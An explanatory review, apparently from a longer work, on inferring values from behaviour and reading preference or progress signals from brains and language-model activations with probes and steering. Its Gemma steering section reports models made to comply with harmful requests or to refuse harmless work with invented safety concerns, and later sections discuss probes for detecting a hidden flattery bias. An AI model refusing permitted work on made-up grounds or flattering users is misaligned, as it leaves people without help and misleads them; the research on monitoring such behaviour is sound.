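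Muehlhauser and Helm also show how a goal based on a brain signal could go wrong. Some neuroscientists think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain small brain regions add to sensations. A very powerful AI that aimed to maximize this gloss might rewire people to get as much of it as possible from lying motionless on the ground. The signal could measure pleasure well in ordinary life and still be a terrible goal, because the AI can change the signal directly.

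The complexity argument and the hidden utility function are compatible only if the model-based system is much more orderly than the brain as a whole. Muehlhauser and Helm offer this as a possibility for further research.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) starts from a different objection, that choices are a poor definition of values. In one task, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. Someone who inferred values from the pointing alone would conclude that the children prefer fewer treats.

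Sotala proposes that values are concepts that carry positive or negative feeling. The brain attaches these feelings to situations that have led to rewards, so the feelings together encode something like the state value in reinforcement learning. An AI would first learn what a particular person finds rewarding, then map which concepts carry which feelings, and use the map to predict how the person would judge new situations. To stop the AI from rewiring people to be easily pleased, Sotala would have it also check its own actions against the person's existing values.

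This proposal also requires a choice between brain signals. The brain processes "wanting" something and "liking" it separately, and an intervention can reduce one without affecting the other. Sotala focuses on liking because it intuitively seems closer to what really matters to people, while wanting without liking seems more like a compulsion. Many people would agree, but a mountaineer who hates climbing might not. Sotala calls this choice a preliminary conjecture and says the paper doesn't consider the neuroscientific evidence in depth.

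In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, argued that humans are not utility maximizers. They often don't know what they want, act against values they profess, and change their values after a conversation. Millidge explains this by proposing that human values are mostly concepts that people absorb from their culture through language. The brain learns these concepts by predicting what it will encounter next, much as a language model learns from text. Links to reward then make some of the concepts feel good or bad, and the feelings spread to related concepts. For example, people who like one political position and keep hearing about it alongside another may come to like the second, even if the two have no logical connection.

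Millidge calls the account speculative and probably wrong in many details, but it fits Brosch and Sander's tentative evidence that principles and likings engage different brain areas. If it is broadly right, recordings of value neurons during choices between drinks would reveal little about someone's idea of fairness, and a large collection of human writing might reveal much more. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) takes a middle position and suggests dividing human values into those we share with other mammals, those that come from human thought, and those that come from thousands of years of cultural evolution. Brain recordings from animals could help only with the first group.

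### Planners and rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behavior, brain structure and neural data. Developers could then give AI systems the relevant ones and leave out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. Someone would have to decide which to include. Inferring the reward functions is already a problem, because the same behavior can fit any reward function.

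Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this with three pieces of notation. A reward function *R* assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The person's policy is π. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behavior if

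p(R) = π

The proof assumes the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what they would do in situations that never arise. Even then, every reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the policy, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output π.

It is also possible to reverse both signs. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Then

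(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A person who competently pursues one set of goals therefore behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goals and is reliably wrong about how to pursue them.

Suppose the shopper now buys chips on every trip. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for chips | Reward for fruit | What an AI maximizing this reward would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Chips |
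| Anti-greedy: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |
| Indifferent: takes chips whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Indifferent: takes chips whatever the rewards are | 0 | 1 | Fruit |

In the last row, the shopper wants fruit but habitually buys chips. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 post had already noticed the trick behind the greedy row, which is that anyone can turn any behavior into a utility function by assigning 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

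When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both signs adds only a few symbols to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites. The explanations in the first three rows of the table are about as simple as possible, because they need almost nothing beyond a description of the behavior.

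A sensible explanation of a real person would also have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible explanations more complex than the empty ones, but they don't prove this part. Their proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short, which seems a mild condition.

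Watching the shopper for longer wouldn't help. If the store moves the chips and the shopper starts buying fruit, that suggests habit, but the greedy planner still fits if the reward for chips depends on which shelf they are on. To rule that out, an observer has to assume the shopper doesn't care about shelves. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption", and say that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants.

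Without any such assumptions, an AI doesn't even have a safe strategy. If one option is worth 1 to the shopper and the other −1, picking the wrong one leaves the shopper 2 points worse off than picking the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better.

### Whether a decoded signal breaks the tie

The theorem concerns behavior, so recordings from inside the brain might still settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter his ego, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will.

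Alice's algorithm would show the difference. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below 50%. But brains have no variable names, and even in an algorithm that has them, this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning.

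*Learning human preferences*, an online follow-up to the theorem, considers an observer who knows an entire algorithm but not what its parts mean. The observer could label one part "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels, and either version would look right. More assumptions narrow the options, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. One commenter asked what happens if no single part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences, and onlookers only calculate them from several parts. More detailed recordings wouldn't help in that case.

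Without such assumptions, the same brain signal can fit opposite accounts of what the shopper values. Suppose certain neurons fire 30 times a second for chips and 10 times for fruit, and the shopper takes the chips. The signal could measure how good each option is, if the shopper has a greedy planner that picks the best one, or how bad each option is, if the shopper has an anti-greedy planner that picks the worst. If researchers then stimulate the neurons until they fire 40 times a second for fruit, the shopper takes the fruit, as both explanations predict. Both also fit a satiety test in which the signal for chips falls after the shopper eats a large bag of them and the shopper switches to fruit.

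So experiments can show that a signal plays a part in choice without showing whether a high reading means "good". To decide that, neuroscientists assume that animals mostly choose what they want, an assumption that also underlies Hayden and Niv's relativity problem. The assumption is very reasonable for a thirsty monkey choosing between juices, and accepting it makes brain data much more useful. The stimulation result, for instance, would then count against the idea that the shopper takes chips whatever the rewards are.

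Cases are harder when reasonable people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Suppose researchers measured everything about the shopper and found that the model-based system favors fruit, the habitual system favors chips, and the shopper enjoys chips more while eating them. Whether an AI should buy the fruit depends on whether the habit is a bias or a preference, and on how much enjoyment matters compared with plans.

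*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) holds that someone who knew both a person's behavior and their irrationality could deduce their preferences. But describing a person's irrationality already means deciding which of their choices were mistakes. Asking the person may not settle which choices were mistakes either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

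## Probes that predict a language model's choices

Researchers can collect tens of thousands of choices from a language model and record the activations that produced them. Probes trained on this data predict new choices far better than brain scans predicted people's choices of snacks. In one model, researchers could also use the probe to control what the model picked, but the same method failed in a larger model. Because the probes learn from choices, it isn't clear that they could reveal a bias that doesn't appear in those choices.

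### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Most of this work uses a method from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and fit what is called a Thurstonian model to the answers. It assumes that an option's utility varies a little each time the chooser considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

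P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose fixing a bug has a mean utility of 2 for an assistant, and writing a poem has a mean of 1. If both have a spread of 0.5, the assistant should pick the bug about 92% of the time. If both have a spread of 2, it should pick the bug only about 64% of the time.

A pool of 6,000 tasks contains about 18 million pairs, too many to test, so an algorithm concentrates on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and on options with few comparisons. The forum post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used this method with the same spread for every task and needed only about 15 comparisons per task. Utilities from three new runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

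Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fit models' choices well. In more capable models, the utility of an uncertain outcome was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as economic theory requires of a rational chooser. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

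### Why every language model has utilities

A good fit is less informative than it sounds, because a language model's way of picking words already has the form of a utility model. The network gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It then picks token *i* with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (e^(u₁/τ) + e^(u₂/τ) + … + e^(uₙ/τ))

Here uᵢ is the token's logit, *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the picks more or less random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is exactly equivalent to choosing the token with the highest value of

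Uᵢ = uᵢ + τ × εᵢ

where each εᵢ is random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution). Economists have used the same model for human choices since the 1970s. With people they have to estimate the utilities, but with an open language model they can simply read the logits.

Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 2 halves the effect of any gap between logits, so an assistant that answered "A" rather than "B" 88% of the time would do so only 73% of the time. The apparent strength of a preference therefore depends partly on temperature, which is set outside the network.

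The equivalence holds whatever the network has learned. A network with random weights also produces logits, so within any one prompt it chooses as if it were maximizing a noisy utility. The logits also belong to the letters "A" and "B" rather than to the options those letters stand for. They come at the end of the computation and represent the decision, much as chosen juice cells do in monkeys. They therefore don't show that the network compared two values to reach that decision.

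Buchanan and Foster tested whether a single set of utilities fits a model's choices across many prompts by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the portfolios consistently, almost never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They nearly always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But moving a portfolio within the list could change how strongly a model favored it. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other, as some studies have found in people. These shifts mostly changed the final choice only when two portfolios were nearly equal.

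Consistency of this kind establishes an axiomatic common currency, meaning a scale that summarizes the choices. But a model could choose consistently without ever computing a value for either portfolio, and a model that is consistent on one kind of question may not be on others. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behavior and found that the two were correlated, but that small changes to the test often changed the answers.

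### Which conversation was better?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to conversations instead of hypothetical outcomes. They put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked the model which one had made it "more happy / less sad". On the resulting scale, coding scored +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33, and users' attempts to get around the model's safety training −1.63.

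For twelve open models, they also trained linear probes on activations recorded at the end of each transcript. Williams reports that the probes predicted the models' preferences with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers. The probes' advantage over guessing was therefore about 95% as large as that of the fitted utilities. The activations contained this information before anyone asked the model to compare the conversations, so the question didn't create it.

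However, a pleasant conversation about someone's creative work differs from an attempted jailbreak in many ways besides how much a model prefers it. A probe could do well by detecting hostility or requests the model has learned to refuse. Steering the models along the probes' directions might have shown whether the models use the information the probes detect, but Ren and colleagues didn't do this.

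In a test for effects on behavior, models given a tool to end conversations tended to use it more in conversations with low utility, though this relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model's judgment that a request is inappropriate could explain both the low rating and the decision to leave.

Ren and colleagues also had models compare bundles of several experiences, which can test whether the utilities of single experiences can be added together. If three conversations have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, measured from a true zero, then the second and third together should be about as good as the first alone. This wouldn't follow from a ranking alone. Bundles can also help locate the zero, since adding a good experience should improve a bundle and adding a bad one should make it worse. According to Williams, the models' comparisons suggested that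 the sizes of the utilities are meaningful, not only their order.

This is a partial version of the test that Hayden and Niv proposed for monkeys, in which neurons should respond to two small drinks as they do to one large one. It is partial because it examines only the models' answers, and a model could judge the bundles correctly by reasoning about them as it answers, without any internal signal that adds the values of their parts. A closer version would train a probe on single conversations and check whether the probe's reading for a bundle predicts how the model compares that bundle with others.

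Williams concludes that the answers alone establish at most an axiomatic common currency. The probes are some evidence for a mechanistic one, an internal value signal that helps produce the choice, but they are inconclusive without steering.

### How 95% became 65%

Accuracy figures for probes can also be badly wrong. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether the activations of a small language model predict which of two replies a *person* preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, is "looped", which means it runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin first reported that a small network trained on the activations picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe 84.5%, but later corrected these figures to 64.7% and 61.5%.

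The first mistake was to test the small network with the preferred reply always in first place. The network had learned to favor whichever reply came first, by an average of 1.26 points on its own scale. If the content alone shifted the score 0.5 points toward the wrong reply, the network would still favor the preferred reply by 0.76 when it came first, and the test would count this as a success. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. The 64.7% comes from scoring each pair in both orders and combining the two scores.

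Kirin made a different mistake with the linear probe, testing it on examples derived from its own training pairs, much like the mistake that nearly gave Smith and colleagues an accuracy above 80% in their snack experiment. A third mistake, in the second version of the paper, instead lowered a probe's accuracy by four to five points. Kirin had shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, which contained the two replies, so some pairs became identical.

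The first version had passed a check for order effects, but that check couldn't detect a constant bonus for the first reply. When Kirin swapped the replies, the scores moved in opposite directions, as they should, which showed only that the network responded to the content.

Kirin also withdrew a claim that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one. A linear probe can't settle this. If it scores the difference between two sets of activations, then

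w·(x_A − x_B) = w·x_A − w·x_B

so it automatically gives each reply a score of its own. The success of a linear probe is therefore no evidence that a network has a separate value for each option, which is the question that divides Hayden and Niv from defenders of value neurons.

### A preference vector in two models

Gilg and colleagues avoided most of these problems. They asked Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B to choose which of two tasks to do. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They randomized the order of the tasks in each pair. They trained the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust it, and tested it on the last 1,000 with utilities from a separate run.

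The probe's input was the activations at the end of a prompt that contained only one task, so those activations couldn't contain the result of a comparison between two tasks on offer. The probe's weights form the "preference vector", a direction in activation space.

The results on the four tests for a value signal differ between the models:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts utilities of new tasks | Correlation of 0.87, or 0.83 for new topics | Correlation of 0.94, or 0.87 for new topics |
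| Survives a change of context | Partly: correlation of 0.24 under an evil persona | Not for a sadistic persona trained into the weights (−0.10) |
| Follows changed valuations | Yes for likes and dislikes in the prompt; reverses for harmful tasks under an evil persona | Yes for likes and dislikes in the prompt; no reversal under an evil persona |
| Changes choices when used for steering | From about 1% to about 99% | Almost no effect |

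The correlation of 0.87 in the first row means that the probe would rank about five in six pairs of tasks correctly, assuming that its readings and the utilities follow bell curves. To check whether the probe was only detecting the content of the tasks, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarizes a text's content as a list of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted utilities better than this baseline, and the margin was wider on new topics.

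The comparison makes a purely descriptive reading less likely but doesn't rule it out. A general text encoder may represent the relevant descriptions less well than Gemma does. The encoder may also represent evaluations, as Gilg and colleagues acknowledge, since people often write about things they consider good or bad.

A better test is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. When the researchers added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", changes in the probe's readings for tasks about cheese had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. The probe also did well when two preferences conflicted, such as when a model told to love mathematics and hate cheese was given a mathematics problem about cheese. The researchers also gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the person's interests.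 In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the reading for the task matching that interest shifted more than the readings for the other 49 tasks.

These experiments resemble the satiety experiments in monkeys, but an instruction like "You adore cheese" does more than change a preference. It also makes cheese relevant to the conversation and indicates which answer the user expects. The conflicting instructions reduce this problem because they don't specify how the model should weigh one preference against the other.

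### Steering Gemma's choices

To test whether Gemma uses this direction, Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks. They added the preference vector to its activations while it processed one task and subtracted the vector while it processed the other. As they increased the vector's strength from −0.06 to +0.06 times the average size of the activations, the probability that Gemma chose the task where they had added the vector rose from about 0.01 to about 0.99. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

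The researchers tried every pair of tasks in both orders, and the effect followed the task rather than its position in the prompt. It therefore can't be a push toward answering "A", which would be like making a monkey reach left. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so a new experiment may find a smaller effect than 0.01 and 0.99 suggest, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

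Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector could make Gemma avoid a task completely, but adding it made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose the task. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks close to the maximum.

The vector affects more than choices between tasks. Adding it throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. In one test, the prompt was a request for help with a business email that would leak news of an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to the part of the prompt about the leak made Gemma less likely to raise the ethical problem.

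This evidence fits a general signal for "this is good", but it could also fit a signal for "this is acceptable" or "go ahead". If the vector represents what the flattering assistant considers acceptable to say, the reading for a flattering answer could be high even if the assistant doesn't particularly like flattery.

### Personas

Gilg and colleagues also instructed Gemma to play characters with different preferences, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They recorded each character's choices and tested whether the probe trained on the default assistant could predict them.

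Under the default assistant persona, the probe scored responses to harmful requests 4.52 points lower on average than responses to similar harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text-encoder probe still scored the responses to harmful requests lower. So the direction that tracks what the assistant favors also seems to partly track what the evil character favors.

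But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the probe read activations at the end of a response that the researchers had written for the model. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank at that position but did not reverse. At the end of the user's request, the gap shrank without reversing in both models, and the text encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the preference vector did.

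Predicting the evil character's individual choices was even harder. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the character's utilities. Those utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, which shows that the probe wasn't just repeating the assistant's preferences. But under the same bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.24 means ranking about 58% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than chance.

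The probe works better for most of the other characters, but its readings are biased toward the preferences of the character it was trained on. The researchers tested probes trained on one character while Gemma played another, leaving out the default assistant. On average, the readings had a correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the character Gemma was playing and 0.67 with those of the character the probe was trained on. A developer relying on such a probe could therefore see mostly the training character's preferences when Gemma was making choices as a different character.

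Steering transferred much better than prediction. With the assistant's vector, the researchers could make every character choose almost any task, and even make the evil character pick harmless ones. This counts against the idea that the vector only makes Gemma follow its persona instructions more closely. Telling Gemma to pick the task it would *least* like to do would test the idea more directly, since a similar instruction reversed value signals in people.

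The evidence is mixed for personas that come from training instead of instructions. In a smaller Llama model, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted some preferences of versions trained to have other characters. The researchers also trained Qwen on sadistic responses until it chose harmful tasks most of the time. The original probe's readings then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist did no better on the original assistant, at 0.05. Bad values that a company introduces by accident would also come from training, so this failure may be more relevant to safety than the success with instructions.

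### Gemma's choices without the vector

Gilg and colleagues tested whether Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector by erasing this direction from the activations for every token and having Gemma choose again. It made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even when they erased the direction in the layer where steering worked best. Erasing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between about 75% and 96% the same.

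The researchers favor the explanation that Gemma's choices depend on many other directions, and that removing a random direction disturbs some of them. They also mention that removing one direction among 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter, but that doesn't easily explain why removing random directions had a larger effect. Under either explanation, researchers can control Gemma's choices by amplifying the vector, but those choices don't normally depend on it. Similarly, the well-practiced rats chose normally without their OFC.

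Other directions also carry information about preferences. When the researchers removed the preference vector from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences on new tasks from familiar topics almost as well as the first. On entirely new topics, its accuracy fell sharply. Several directions can therefore predict preferences on held-out tasks, and only testing on held-out topics distinguishes the preference vector from the others.

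Gemma processes a prompt in a series of layers. Steering worked in layers 17 to 26, but the probe was most accurate later, around layer 32. By then, the choice between two tasks seems to be stored at the marker that ends the user's message. In one set of tests, copying the activations at this marker from a prompt with the tasks in the opposite order reversed about 84% of choices. When the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied activations still reversed about 31%. Part of what the marker stores is therefore the position of the chosen task, which carries no information about the task's value.

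The probe predicted utilities even better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering at the layer where it was most accurate changed the chance of choosing a task by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering didn't help. The Qwen test was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and this may make steering along a single direction less effective. The result shows that an accurate probe can fail to provide control over choices, but it doesn't show that Qwen lacks a value signal.

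Williams calls the Gemma results the strongest evidence so far for something close to a mechanistic common currency that acts at the moment of choice. That seems right, because the probe reads each option separately and steering changes which option the model chooses. Given the results of erasing the vector, Williams adds that the researchers have found at most part of the mechanism. Williams also notes the failure in Qwen.

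### Errors that the choices never showed

The flattering assistant is a harder case, because the honest answer is usually also the pleasing one. If the two coincide in every choice a developer collects, the utilities fitted to those choices would be the same for a flattering assistant as for an honest one. Could a probe trained on those utilities still reveal the flattery?

Whether a probe that fits its training data also predicts choices in new cases may depend on what the network represents. Suppose a network records whether an answer is honest (1 or 0) and whether it is pleasing (1 or 0). If every answer in the training data is either both or neither, a probe could predict the assistant's utilities perfectly from honesty, from pleasingness or from a mixture. Training usually penalizes large weights, which favors a weight of 0.5 on each, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The probe would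 then give a blunt honest answer and a pleasing false one the same reading of 0.5, whichever the assistant prefers.

Now suppose the network also has a value variable, which follows honesty in the honest assistant and pleasingness in the flattering one. The probe gives each of the three numbers a weight of about a third:

| Assistant | Reading for the blunt honest answer | Reading for the pleasing false answer |
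|---|---|---|
| Honest, no value variable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flattering, no value variable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest, with a value variable | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Flattering, with a value variable | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With a value variable, the probe detects the flattery even though nothing in its training data distinguished the two assistants. In a real network, many other features would also correlate with honest and pleasing answers, so the probe would put a smaller share of its weight on the value variable, and the warning could be too weak to notice.

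Developers could increase that share by training the probe on choices in which the assistant's preferences change while the tasks stay the same. A task's description then no longer predicts its utility, but a value variable still does. Gilg and colleagues found some support for this. With the same total of 2,000 training tasks, probes trained on four personas correlated with a new persona's preferences at 0.71 on average, compared with 0.49 for probes trained on one.

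Researchers could test whether a probe can detect a bias that is absent from the choices it learned from. They could train an assistant to flatter users only in medical conversations, then train a probe on its choices on every other topic. They would then compare the probe's readings for honest and flattering medical answers with readings from an assistant that wasn't trained to flatter. If flattering answers got higher readings than honest ones only in the assistant trained to flatter, the probe would have detected the bias.

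## Reward and progress signals inside trained networks

Gilg and colleagues' probe read how much a model favored a task before starting it. Other researchers look for a signal of how well a task is going while the model works on it. The two can differ, since an assistant might prefer writing poems to filling in forms but be more confident of success halfway through a form than halfway through a poem.

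The second quantity is a kind of state value, the total future reward expected from the present situation. Language models seem to contain something like it. But a researcher can learn little about a network's values from its estimate of its progress without also knowing what counts as progress for that network.

### State value and surprise

In reinforcement learning, a learner can improve its estimates of state value by comparing each prediction with the next one. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

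δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the state value before a step, V(s′) is the state value after it, and *r* is any reward that arrives during the step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a model is solving a math problem and earns a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If γ is 1, the state value is the chance of ending up with the right answer. The model starts with a 40% chance, then finds a useful substitution that raises it to 70%. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the model then drops a minus sign and its chance falls to 20%, the next error is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5.

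Dopamine neurons in animals follow roughly this pattern, firing more when things go better than expected and less when they go worse. The signal that Miller and colleagues found in the rat orbitofrontal cortex seems to supply the expectation that outcomes are compared with.

Developers can train a language model with rewards even if the model contains neither quantity. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a separate program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one answer in four is right, the average score is 0.25. The training algorithm then makes the right answer more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, in proportion to 0.25. This arithmetic happens outside the network, which never receives the scores as input.

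Xu and colleagues still see a reason to expect value information in a capable model. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, the best policy π satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and τ is a temperature. The policy therefore carries information about value. But it carries only the difference between Q and V. As with utilities fitted to choices, this shows which action is better and by how much, but not whether the model's prospects are excellent or terrible. This is the same kind of gap as in Hayden and Niv's four-action example. If researchers find state value in a network, it contains more than it needed for picking the next action.

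### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for state value in a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained a small two-layer network, a more flexible probe than a linear one, to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer would be correct. Then they removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe predicted about as well with under 1% of the inputs as with all of them, and the researchers call the remaining inputs "value neurons".

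They took the reading before the model had written a single word of its answer. To score it, they used the chance that a question the model went on to get right received a higher reading than one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the averages over four models and two sets of questions:

| Predictor of a right answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
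| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.60 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the answer's first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons predict success best, but the number of words in the question predicts it nearly as well. In the smallest model, question length predicted success on math problems better than the value neurons did (0.77 against 0.71). The researchers also chose the number of neurons that gave the best score, which slightly inflates the result. At this early stage, the neurons may mostly reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of an answer, when the model can use its whole solution, the score was mostly above 0.8.

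To identify "dopamine neurons", the researchers needed the temporal-difference errors. They restarted the model several times from the end of each paragraph of a solution and counted how often it reached the right answer. The error is the change in this success rate from one paragraph to the next. Neuroscientists can't do this with a monkey because they can't return it to the same moment and let it choose again.

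A small share of the hidden state again did about as well as all of it. One neuron's activity jumped when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dropped when the model made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. But across the layers of one model, the probe's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the measured errors, even though the researchers tested it only on changes of more than 30 percentage points.

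The signal is still useful. When the researchers used a probe on the best layer to pick each new paragraph from four candidates, three models solved an average of 72.3% of math problems, compared with 66.1% when the pick was random. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a related signal in Meta's Llama 3 70B while the model learned reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in its prompt.

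Reward training doesn't seem to create the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen model with two versions that other developers had trained with rewards, counting the top 1% of neurons in each model as value neurons. Roughly 44% of the ordinary model's value neurons were also value neurons in each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The probes also worked on new material to some extent. A probe trained on harder math problems predicted success on grade-school problems with a score of 0.69, slightly better than the 0.66 achieved using question length.

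### What happens without the value neurons

One of the reward-trained Qwen models normally solved 75.2% of a set of math problems. When the researchers set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, accuracy fell to 20.3% on average across the four layers they tried, and to 1.2% for one of them. Zeroing a random 1% of neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons had little effect on questions that only required recalling a fact.

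The fall to 1.2% looks more like general damage than evidence that a model needs a sense of its own progress in order to reason, because a model could lose that sense and still do arithmetic correctly. Answer length alone could also make reasoning look much more fragile than recall, since small faults add up over a long answer. If the damage caused one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, about 37% of 1,000-token answers would contain no fatal error, compared with 99% of ten-token answers.

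Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. One of their concerns is that the value neurons may overlap with the few positions in the hidden state where activations are unusually large, which a model may need for everything it does. Zeroing several other sets of unusual positions did much less harm, so the overlap is probably not the full explanation. A more informative test would be to nudge the reading up or down and check whether the model persists with bad approaches or abandons good ones.

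### Few neurons or many copies

The other 99% of the hidden state may also carry the information, even though a probe needs only 1%. Suppose a thousand positions carry noisy copies of the same estimate. A probe that reads the ten best copies will do nearly as well as one that reads them all, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the signal is in only ten places. To check for other copies, a researcher could delete the value neurons from the recordings and train a new probe on the rest. When Gilg and colleagues deleted their preference vector and trained a new probe, it still worked well on familiar topics.

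Other recent work makes it more plausible that single neurons are worth looking at. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used those neurons to trace which parts of a model produce a given behavior. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that split activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Interpretability researchers had trained them because they assumed that a neuron usually mixes unrelated concepts.

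This supports Xu and colleagues' approach only indirectly, because "neuron" means different things in the two papers. Arora and colleagues use it for a unit that carries out a small computation, while Xu and colleagues use it for a position in a shared list that every layer reads from and adds to. A single unit can write to thousands of those positions at once, so a signal could come from a few units and still be spread over the whole list.

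How concentrated the signal is matters more for removing it than for reading it. A developer can monitor progress from a few good copies of the signal, but deleting those copies might not stop the model from using the others.

### A maze with neutral symbols

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models with rewards and punishments in an environment with as little meaning as possible, then examined what changed inside the models.

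The environment was a text-based maze. As Williams describes it, each prompt gave the model's location and the emoji on each neighboring tile, and the model answered with N, E, S or W. One emoji marked a reward, another marked a penalty, and a third marked ordinary path, which carried a tiny penalty per step. The researchers picked emojis without obvious good or bad associations, such as a ruler and a rolodex, and checked that the results didn't depend on which emoji had which role.

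After training, the researchers computed a reward vector by taking the average activations on routes that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracting the average for all other routes. They computed a punishment vector the same way for the penalized emoji. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. They could have pointed in other directions because some routes ended on ordinary path tiles. With only two kinds of route, the vectors would have been exactly opposite, since each would be one average minus the other.

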